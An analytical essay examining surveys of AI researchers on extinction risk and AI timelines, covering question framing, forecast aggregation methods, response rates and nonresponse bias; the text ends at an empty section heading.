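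Grace adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the huge drop only once, and that answers given after a list of rare events aren't necessarily better. The second point seems right. Someone who gives AI-caused extinction a 1 in 30 million chance is saying that it is a hundred times less likely than a given person's death by lightning, and forecasts about new technology go wrong far too often for anyone to be that confident. Karger thinks that examples from across the whole range would probably improve forecasts of rare events, but he says this still needs testing.

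Her last argument is that if people settled on much smaller numbers after encountering other rare events, those who had thought most about AI's effects should give lower answers, but in ESPAI they give similar or somewhat higher ones. This is weak evidence, because worry is a reason to think about the subject, and a researcher who decided years ago that the risk was one in a million probably stopped reading about it.

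FRI's forecasters offer a better test, since they spent a long time on the question whatever they believed. Over the tournament, the AI experts' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. In a later project, FRI brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI, and they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. The sceptics put the risk at 0.1%, which is far below 5% but still 30,000 times the graduates' answer in odds.

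People who reflect at length can halve their estimates, and committed sceptics give estimates below 1%, but neither group came close to one in a million. The graduates' second answers look more like a reaction to the list than like the estimates people reach after careful thought.

### What would settle it

In September 2024 Karger said that his team had not yet tried the examples on experts or superforecasters. AI researchers work with probabilities and many already have views about AI's future, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but how much smaller is unknown. A shift a thousand times weaker than the graduates' would still turn 5% into about 1 in 12,000.

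ESPAI could easily run the four-group experiment, since its software already assigns versions at random. The 2,778 respondents of 2023 would split into groups of about 690 people each, more than the 655 who answered the 100-year version. If the examples lowered answers in both percentages and odds, the examples would be the cause. If answers were lower in odds even without examples, the answer format would be the cause. Asking about a few events with known frequencies in both formats would also show which format makes these respondents more accurate. Pavel Atanasov, who works with FRI, is leading a large experiment of this kind. Its early results, from a few hundred people, suggested that some ways of asking about unlikely events produce more accurate answers than others.

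A cheaper check is to ask people what they meant. AI Impacts already tests its questions on volunteers who think aloud as they answer. An interviewer could tell someone who gives 5% that this means 1 in 20 and ask whether they want to change their answer.

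## What do researchers name as worries when extinction is not suggested to them?

All the survey questions discussed so far used the word "extinction". In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers a question that didn't mention it: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of the answers named existential risk. The UCL team presents this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. The 3% can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 5%, because the 5% is a probability, not a share of respondents.

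### How the UCL team ran its survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI sections of the paper-sharing website arXiv. They emailed 99,516 of the 165,226 authors, picked at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment. The analysis covers 4,260 people, which is 4% of those invited. The response rate is 7.6% if it counts everyone who started the survey.

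The UCL survey drew on a broader group than ESPAI. Anyone who had posted a paper in those sections was eligible, including people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it, while ESPAI invited only authors from six selective venues. Three quarters of the UCL respondents said their job mostly involves AI, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Sampling may explain some of the difference between the two surveys' results.

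The team published its first results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The full analysis of the open question followed in March 2026.

The open question drew 3,718 written answers. The team tried sorting them with topic-modelling software, found it unhelpful, and sorted them by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and came up with 65 categories. The team cut these to 51 and applied them to all the answers, with up to three categories for each. Karanam, who spent a summer as the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

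### What the researchers wrote

These are the eight most common worries, followed by four that bear on extinction.

| Worry | Share of answers | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | People using AI to do harm on purpose |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
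| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI systems |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% | Changes to relationships, norms and social structures |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes from AI systems |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
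| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning due to automation |

The reported 3% is therefore 3.4%, or about 126 people. The category shares add up to about 137% because many respondents who were asked for one thing named two or three.

Existential risk came sixteenth on the full list, but the ranking depends on how finely the coders divided the answers. They counted existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment separately, whereas the loss-of-control version of ESPAI's question combines all three in one sentence. If no answer fell into more than one of these categories, together they would make up 8.4% of answers and rank fourth, just ahead of jobs. Adding the vaguer categories "advanced AI" and "safety" would bring the total to 12% at most. Both totals are upper limits and may overstate concern about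 extinction, since someone who writes about alignment may be thinking of a biased loan decision rather than extinction.

Merging categories also raises the share of answers about how people use AI. Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Under any grouping, more researchers worry about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself.

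Respondents' top worries varied with their views about the technology's future. About half of the UCL respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with human-level ability across most tasks, is inevitable, and about a quarter disagreed. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, against 1% of those who did not. Someone who doubts that AGI will ever exist has little reason to name it as a top worry. Hype was the top worry for 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 10% of those who did not.

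### Why both results can be right

The open question measures what comes to mind first, while the extinction questions measure how likely people think a named event is, so neither result can be worked out from the other. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity and a 95% chance that fake videos will distort elections can write "misinformation" in the UCL survey and "5" in ESPAI without contradicting herself. If every researcher were like her, nobody would name existential risk in the UCL survey, but the ESPAI median would be 5%. If instead a tenth of researchers were certain of extinction and the rest gave it no chance, 10% would name it in the UCL survey, but the ESPAI median would be zero.

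The UCL survey shows how much an open question can undercount a concern. When given a list of possible harms, 77% of respondents chose misinformation, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, but only 8.8% had written about it in the open question. Similarly, 65% chose the use of personal data without consent from the list, while 4.0% of the written answers mentioned privacy. The 8.8% doesn't mean that the other respondents were unconcerned about misinformation, and the 3.4% for existential risk needs the same caution.

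The public shows a similar gap. Rethink Priorities reports that in surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI when asked an open question about existential risks. But when Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI, the median answer was about 15%.

People can also interpret "most worries you" differently. One person might name the harm they consider most likely, another the worst harm, and a third a harm recently in the news. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts picked the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most over the next five years. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use, which counted as one area, ranked eighth by concern but twentieth when specialists in each area rated how severe the harm would be. One explanation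 given in the study is salience, meaning that some risks come to mind more easily than others.

The two surveys are harder to reconcile for respondents who gave high probabilities. On ESPAI's general version, about a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at roughly 20% or more. Someone who puts it at 5% could easily name misinformation as their top worry, but it would be much stranger for someone who puts it at 20% to worry more about something else. Yet even by the most generous count, only 12% of UCL respondents named such an outcome as their top worry.

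The difference in samples might explain part of this, and some researchers might reserve the word "worry" for problems that already exist. Some people who type 20% or 50% may also not hold the belief firmly enough for it to affect what they worry about. If so, the mean of 16.2% is less trustworthy than the median, because it depends heavily on those high answers.

The UCL question doesn't measure how many of the people who named something else also take extinction seriously, and ESPAI's extinction questions don't cover whether researchers think the risk deserves more attention than jobs or bias. Both surveys also predate a lot of progress in AI. The UCL survey closed in July 2024, before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew noted.

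### Does the question suggest the answer?

Some researchers object that asking about extinction makes people take it more seriously than they otherwise would. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 ESPAI questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. He said almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

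In a related criticism, O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of their views. They also point out that the organisation running the survey focuses on existential risk.

Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the five-outcome question, which tells people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. It doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, because someone who thinks such machines are impossible can answer zero. Naming a mechanism would address Van Erven's complaint, but the one version that did so, loss of control, drew higher answers. ESPAI's published answers vary widely, from people who see no risk to the one in ten who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 25% chance. However, ESPAI's extinction questions can't capture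 a view that doesn't fit into a probability, such as "this is the wrong thing to ask".

There is good evidence that prompts can steer people. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, but quoting only one figure could make the same group sound worried or dismissive.

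Katja Grace has answered critics that people have often claimed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that it is worth at least one survey to find out whether this is true. An open question is a poor test of that claim because people can take a risk seriously without it being the first one they think of. Researchers also have to name an event to ask how likely it is. A better objection is that ESPAI names extinction prominently, and the effect of this prominence is partly known. The mean estimate was 9% when extinction was an example attached to one of five outcomes and 16.2% when it had its own question.

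AI Impacts says in its FAQ that the survey did not open with extinction. Half of the respondents first rated a list of other risks, which the FAQ calls "everyday".

### The eleven scenarios

That list contained eleven scenarios, and 1,345 people rated how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. Grace and colleagues report the share who chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the five highest-rated:

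- AI making it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes: 86%
- AI systems manipulating large-scale trends in public opinion: 79%
- AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%
- Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations: 73%
- AI worsening economic inequality: 71%

When AI Impacts asked about many harms side by side, it got much the same ordering as the UCL team, with misinformation at or near the top. A scenario in which a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe because its goals are wrong ranked seventh by extreme concern. Even so, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, as was true of every scenario on the list. A reader who knew only this part of ESPAI would probably describe AI researchers much as O'Donovan and colleagues do.

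Grace and colleagues note that a scenario can seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the ratings don't distinguish between these reasons. Deepfakes were already common in 2023, so the 86% rating may reflect how likely they are more than how much damage people expect from them.

The list also includes items that are not "everyday", such as engineered viruses and two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals, one of which ends in catastrophe. Half of the respondents therefore read about a rogue AI before they reached the page that mentions human extinction. The list may have made extinction seem remote next to more familiar problems, or it may have made people more worried.

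Nobody seems to have published a test of which happened, although the data for one exist. AI Impacts assigned the scenarios at random and has released the anonymised answers, so anyone could compare the five-outcome answers of people who had rated the scenarios with those of people who had not. Each group has about 1,350 people. If their answers varied as much as those to the general extinction question, with a standard deviation of 23 points, the standard error of the difference between the two means would be

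23 × √(1/1,345 + 1/1,359) ≈ 0.9 points.

A two-point shift in the 9% mean would therefore probably be detectable. A smaller shift could go undetected, but it would matter less.

The closest published test concerns a different question, how much society should prioritise AI safety research. All respondents saw a list of examples that included work on long-term existential risks, and in 2023 half of them saw an extra example about reducing bias. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' answers (p = 0.564). This is only weak reassurance about order effects, because adding one line to a list is a much smaller change than showing a page of eleven scenarios.

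### Extinction or disempowerment

All three questions count permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so even a respondent unaffected by the wording would not have given a probability of extinction alone. AI Impacts chose the broader phrase to include outcomes in which people survive but have effectively lost control of their future for good.

People can disagree about what belongs in that group. Two hard cases are benevolent rule by machines and a human dictator who uses AI to rule forever. In the second case, it isn't obvious whether humanity has lost power or only most people have.

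The answers can't be split into extinction and disempowerment afterwards. Someone who typed 5% may have meant 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse, or nothing for extinction. If everyone answered consistently, the median for literal extinction could be anywhere from 0% up to the 5% median for the combined event. In the FAQ, Grace lists reasons to think that extinction's share is low. Some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about issues other than extinction. She adds that "risk of extinction" is a misleading summary if respondents did give extinction a low share, especially since the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind.

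Some evidence points the other way. The AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave a median of 3% when asked about AI-caused extinction alone, and only by 2100. This small group was recruited for its interest in such risks, so its answers may not generalize to conference authors. In ESPAI's list, the scenario closest to disempowerment, in which powerful AI systems with bad goals leave people with less say in decisions, ranked tenth of eleven. It drew less extreme concern than the scenario in which a system with wrong goals causes a catastrophe. But having less say in decisions is milder than a permanent loss of power, which could explain the lower rating.

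The UCL survey's "existential risk" category is also broader than extinction. It covers fears of "catastrophic or irreversible harm", and its sample answer is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". The 3.4% therefore doesn't count only people who worry most about extinction.

AI Impacts could ask about the two outcomes separately. The answers would probably add up to more than 5%, because people tend to give higher totals when they estimate the parts of an event separately, but they would show for the first time how much of the 5% figure is about human extinction.

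## How much did wording change the forecasts of when machines match humans?

The largest framing effects in ESPAI come from questions about dates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every job. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for jobs, 69 years later, even though the two questions mean almost the same thing.

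### Every task or every job

The question about tasks used the definition of HLMI, and 1,714 people answered it. The question about jobs, which 774 people answered, was about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Both questions included instructions to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

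FAOL can't come later than HLMI, because jobs consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every job. It could come earlier, since some tasks belong to no job. Yet respondents put FAOL later in every round, by 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. In 2016 they even put one particular job after HLMI. According to AI Impacts, the median time to a 50% chance was 50 years for automating the work of an AI researcher and 40 years for HLMI.

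This is the same kind of inconsistency as in the extinction answers, where people also gave the more demanding event the higher probability. They rated extinction from loss of control of AI as more likely than extinction from AI in general.

### What might explain the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause, but they list several candidates. One is the series of questions that came before FAOL. As AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows, respondents first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and forecast that too. People who got the HLMI question were not asked these questions first.

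Asking about the last job to be automated just before asking about all jobs probably matters a good deal, because machines can do all jobs only once they can do the hardest one. In 2016 the median time to a 50% chance of automation was 100 years for the last job and 90 years for all jobs, so people seem to have roughly repeated the answer they had just given. Someone asked about "every task" with no examples may picture a typical task instead of the hardest.

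People may also imagine different things when they read "task" and "occupation". In test interviews, the team got the impression that some people include physical work when they think about jobs but not when they think about tasks. The jobs that respondents expected to be automated last give this limited support. Computer and mathematical work was named most often (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), and management and the arts were also in the top five.

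The interviews also suggested that some people read FAOL as a question about adoption, despite the instruction. That reading would make the forecasts later, since employers could take decades to replace workers after it became possible. But the 2016 respondents gave a median of 10 years for an even chance of automating truck driving and 13.5 years for retail sales, which are early dates for anyone thinking about when employers will have replaced every worker in those jobs. The journal version does not mention either misreading.

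The last possible explanation is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so those asked about FAOL could allow for wars or economic collapse. In the published curves, the HLMI forecast reaches 50% in 2047. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, puts the FAOL forecast at only 20% in 2051. If the condition were the only difference, respondents would have to see roughly a 60% chance that some disaster holds science back before 2050 (50% × 40% = 20%), which few people are likely to believe.

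AI Impacts could test both effects directly by asking some respondents the job questions before the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and by adding the condition to the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) for others.

The survey also provided a third estimate of the date. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level ability their own research area had covered since they joined it, and AI Impacts extended that pace into the future. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This is only weak evidence for the earlier date, because one research area reaching human level is a much smaller achievement than machines doing everything.

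### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also split respondents by answer format. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents gave a number of years for each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). In the fixed-years format, they gave a probability for each of three time spans (10, 20 and 40 years, with 50 instead of 40 for FAOL).

In 2023, some researchers were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and others were asked for the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The median answers in the first format were 5, 20 and 50 years. A researcher who gave those answers should, in the second format, give between 10% and 50% for 10 years, 50% for 20 years, and between 50% and 90% for 40 years. The median answers in the second format were 10%, 30% and 50%, so the median chance reached 50% at 40 years instead of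 20.

| Median answers, 2023 | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 40 or 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

The question format alone doubled the forecast time to a 50% chance of HLMI, from 17 years with fixed probabilities to 34 years with fixed years. These figures come from the combined curves for each format, which draw on 875 and 837 people.

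The pattern also appears in forecasts other than HLMI. In Adamczewski's analysis of the answers about retail salespeople, the median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by then. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that question format affected answers to all its forecasting questions in 2016, and that it also had an effect in the pilot studies.

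Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts. Earlier surveys of AI researchers used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting tend to use fixed years. AI Impacts gives the two equal weight. One possible reason for the difference in forecasts is that the fixed-probabilities format implies that the event will become likely at some point. Someone who doubts this has to write "never", which few people do, but can answer 0% in the fixed-years format.

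### How three answers become one curve

The date 2047 is not an answer that anyone gave. AI Impacts calculates it in two steps, and the first is to draw a curve through each person's three answers. The curve shows the probability that the event has happened by each year. AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%:

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

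Here t is the number of years from now, Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%, k sets the curve's shape, and θ sets how far it stretches. The software picks k and θ by least squares, which minimizes the sum of (p − F(t))² over the person's three answers. For the researcher who answered 5, 20 and 50 years, k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fit very closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those times.

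AI Impacts then averages the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. The forecast date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%.

Adamczewski found faults in the first step, fitting a curve to each respondent's answers. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two answers but usually not three. When the fit is bad, the gamma curve tends to match two answers and miss the one at 10% or 90%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This happens because least squares gives an error of a few points the same weight near 100% as near 50%, though near 100% it is a far bigger change in the odds. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

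Adamczewski checked whether these faults mattered by using a measure of error that penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily, and then more flexible curves that pass through all three answers. The combined forecast hardly changed in either case, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The second step matters much more. Taking the median of everyone's probabilities for each year, instead of the mean, gives lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for later years. The difference is large for FAOL because opinion is split. By 2100, many respondents' curves are near zero, many are near 100%, and fewer are in between.

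| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the forecasts above it. Pooling the two groups with a mean would give a date between theirs, so the earlier date must come from using the median. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

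Averaging the years directly doesn't work because AI Impacts records an answer of "never" as 100 million years. A handful of such answers raises the mean time to a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) to about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski is moderately confident that pooling HLMI and FAOL is right, because readers remember one headline number and will otherwise pick the one they like. Of 20 articles that cited the January 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The case against pooling is that the pooled date, 2073, is not an answer to either question. Equal weighting also avoids deciding whether the FAOL answers deserve more weight, because the job questions made people think harder, or less weight, because people misread FAOL as adoption.

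### What carries over to extinction

The researchers who gave these dates also answered the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues suggest that their expertise and training with numbers may protect them from the huge shift that college graduates showed when they answered in odds. The timing answers are a reason to doubt this, because the researchers' median chance of full automation within 20 years was 30% with one wording and 2% with another. Grace and colleagues concede that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question move the answers this much, even the combined answers are not an accurate guide.

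The 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts makes the effect of wording look bigger than it would if measured in probabilities, because the FAOL curve climbs so slowly that a modest difference in probability becomes a long delay. Around 2050, the combined forecasts are roughly 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL, a factor of two and a half. The medians for the three extinction wordings differ by a factor of two.

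The extinction questions have no direct counterpart to the effect of answer format, because they ask for one probability rather than pairs of probabilities and years. The 100-year version comes closest, since it fixes a date and asks for a probability. AI Impacts could reverse it by asking in how many years the chance of extinction will reach 5%. Judging by the HLMI answers, people would give earlier dates than their probabilities imply, which would make the risk look higher.

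Asking about specific cases first, as the job-by-job questions do, might also raise estimates of extinction risk. Full automation requires machines to master every job, so thinking about a hard job makes full automation seem further off. But extinction could happen by any one of several routes, so respondents who had just considered engineered viruses, war and loss of control one at a time would probably give a higher overall probability.

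The choice between mean and median matters for extinction too, since the mean for the general version of the question is more than three times the median. Some forecasters prefer a third summary, the geometric mean of odds, which gives much more weight to very low answers. It combines forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%, while their ordinary mean is about 5%. But a single answer of 0% makes the result for the whole group zero, unless someone answers 100%.

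The timing answers also allow a check on the 100-year version, whose mean implied that almost nine tenths of the extinction risk falls within the next century. If extinction mostly depends on machines that can do everything, nine tenths of the chance of such machines should also fall within the century. The HLMI forecast roughly fits because it passes 80% in 2110, but the FAOL forecast is only a little above 50% a hundred years out. If respondents thought about dates at all when they considered extinction, they seem to have had something like the HLMI timeline in mind.

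## Who answered the surveys, and who did not?

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its surveys did not respond. The response rate was 21.5% in 2016, 17.3% in 2022 and 15.0% in 2023.

The 2023 survey's response rate depends on who counts as invited. Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 authors, found email addresses for 20,066 of them and emailed them all. Of those emails, 1,607 bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 working addresses. The 2,778 people who responded are 15.0% of the working addresses, 13.8% of the addresses found and 12.7% of the names. The first figure is the usual response rate because it excludes people whose invitations never arrived. But those people and the authors with no known address are missing from the results too, so AI Impacts heard from only about one in eight of the people it set out to survey.

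### How the response rates compare

Other teams have emailed authors from similar venues. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports on a 2019 survey of people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML the year before, in which 524 of 2,652 people (20%) responded. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which covers other questions from the same survey, gives a response rate of 17%, based on a total of 3,030. The larger total probably includes the people from ESPAI's 2016 round, whom the team also contacted. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a May 2024 survey that asked authors from leading AI venues whether machines could have experiences. About 6% of those invited responded, or 582 people.

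| Survey | People invited | People who responded | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 19.8% |
| ESPAI 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17.3% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15.0% |
| UCL, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% |

Katja Grace contrasts ESPAI's 15% response rate with UCL's 4%. ESPAI's figure includes anyone who answered at least one question, so UCL's 7.6% is the fairer comparison, though it is still only about half of ESPAI's rate.

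Asking people face to face seems to work much better. At three AI conferences in 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee picked attendees at random and emailed the survey to those who agreed to take it. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 164 of the 406 people who agreed (40%) completed it. The rate must be lower if it also counts those who said no in person.

Grace and colleagues describe a 15% response rate as within the typical range for a large expert survey. They cite Michael Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, in which the median response rate was 26%. Surveys with longer invitation lists tended to have lower rates, and Hamilton expected about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. They also mention a survey of life scientists with a 15.7% response rate.

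A survey with a typical response rate can still be badly biased. Hamilton's figures help readers judge how well a team recruits, but many of those 199 surveys may have been biased too. A response rate only limits how large the bias could be, because the more people are missing, the further their answers could move the result.

In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called "lilly" criticized the survey for its nonresponse. Many AI researchers seem unconcerned about the risks, lilly argued, and may not have opened a survey on such a loaded subject. The medical journal JAMA asks for response rates above 60%, and no survey in the table comes near that. Lilly also thought the survey's 15% response rate was poor compared with Hamilton's 26%, since AI Impacts probably paid people more than most other large surveys did.

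### Did only 4% answer the extinction question?

A more popular criticism uses a much lower response rate. In 2022, 162 people answered the loss-of-control version of the extinction question, the source of the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Mathias Sundin divided 162 by the 4,271 people invited and concluded that the question had a response rate of 4%. Others have made the same argument, including Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who criticises alarm about AI.

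The calculation is wrong because the survey software showed that question only to a random subset of respondents, as with the small counts in 2023. Sundin repeats the mistake by dividing 162 by the 738 people who took the survey and calling the result, 22%, low.

Splitting the respondents at random makes the results less precise, but it doesn't bias them. With 162 answers, a share near one half has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162), or 3.9 percentage points. If everyone who took the survey had answered that version, the "half" who gave at least 10% could easily have been 43% or 57%.

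In 2023, 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions of the extinction question, and 97% answered the five-outcome question. In 2022, only 311 of the 738 respondents (42%) answered either of the two versions then in use. AI Impacts says it gave those questions to only a subset of respondents that year.

The simplest part of the criticism holds up. In 2022, 3,533 of the 4,271 people invited did not take part, and random assignment does not correct for any bias this causes. Sundin is also right that authors at two machine learning conferences are not a representative sample of AI researchers.

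### Getting more people to answer

About 97% of those who did not respond in 2023 never opened the questionnaire. If their views about extinction kept them from responding, they must have guessed the subject from the emails or already known about the survey.

This is why the vague invitation matters. In 2016 it did not mention the survey's content, but in 2023 it linked to earlier rounds, which could have revealed the topic. Grace thinks a reader who followed the links would have had to look for a while before finding any mention of extinction. That is true of the paper on the 2016 round, whose abstract covers only dates. But on the 2022 results page, the 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome is the second point in the summary of results, though that summary follows a long account of the methods.

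Reminders had the clearest effect on the response rate. In 2022, trial versions of the invitation had a response rate of 8% to 9%, and repeated reminders raised it to about 17%, so roughly half of the respondents needed more than one email. If AI Impacts kept the response dates, it could compare these people's answers with those of people who replied at once. Late repliers are probably more like the people who never reply, so a difference between the two groups would be a warning of nonresponse bias.

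The reports about payment seem to conflict. Offering $50 raised the response rate in the 2023 pilot, but Grace (2023) did not think that payment, usually $50, had made a large difference in the 2022 round. When lilly suggested inviting fewer people and offering each $100, Grace answered that she had tried $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly asked whether that drop was statistically significant.

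Probably it was not. Grace says her 2022 trials of the invitation were not a careful experiment. She was trying to raise the response rate, so she sent tiny batches one after another, changed several things at once and concentrated on whatever looked promising. If 8% of people respond and each batch has 100 people, the standard error of the difference between two batches is

√(2 × 0.08 × 0.92 / 100) ≈ 3.8 percentage points,

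which is nearly half the response rate itself. A useful effect of payment could easily have gone unnoticed. The 2023 pilot had 1,003 people in each group, which cuts the standard error to 1.2 points, and chance alone decided who got the offer. It is the better evidence, and it suggests that $50 works better than nothing. It says little about whether $100 works better than $50. The extra money may not matter to well-paid people, and a large sum from a stranger might even look like a scam.

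Payment may also change who responds. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that people who take a survey for the money are less likely to be taking it because of their views. As a drawback, he added, payment may make academics and junior employees more likely to respond than others.

Grace also tested whether the survey team's reputation attracted worried researchers. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its warnings about advanced AI. Some invitations had no logo. All the logo combinations got similar response rates. Response rates varied more between affiliations, but in no pattern that made sense. The rate was especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together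 with its Future of Humanity Institute.

These trials used the same small batches as the payment trials and measured only the response rate. If a MIRI logo attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics, the response rate would stay the same but the answers would be more pessimistic. A better test would compare the answers people gave under each logo.

### What is known about the people who did not reply

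Conference authors are easy to look up, so survey teams can compare those who replied with those who did not. In 2023 Grace's team compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents by gender, region, career stage, citations and employer, using public information. The table shows each group's response rate as a share of the overall rate.

| Group | Share of the overall rate | Approximate response rate | How the group's answers differed |
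|---|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% | 9% | Same 5% median on the extinction questions as academics |
| Women | 66% | 10% | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10% | Citations had no significant effect on the expected date of HLMI |
| Studied in Asia as undergraduates | 84% | 13% | Expected HLMI 11 years earlier; median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% for North America and Europe |

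Women are only about one in ten of the researchers, so their absence can't change the overall result much. The shortage of people who studied in Asia probably makes the published extinction figures slightly too low, whereas critics suspect they are too high. On the five-outcome question, though, people who studied in Asia gave "extremely bad" the same 5% median as everyone else and "extremely good" a higher median, so including more of them would not make every result more pessimistic.

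The industry figure is the most troubling, because some of these researchers build the AI systems the surveys ask about. The agreement between industry and academic respondents is reassuring only if the 9% of industry researchers who replied think like the 91% who did not. The same doubt applies to every row, because nonrespondents' gender and employer can be found on their web pages, but their opinions about extinction usually can't.

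After the 2016 survey, AI Impacts made a similar check of 399 nonrespondents and found that they differed only slightly from respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* concludes that this rules out a large bias from those characteristics but not from unmeasured ones.

### The 2019 survey

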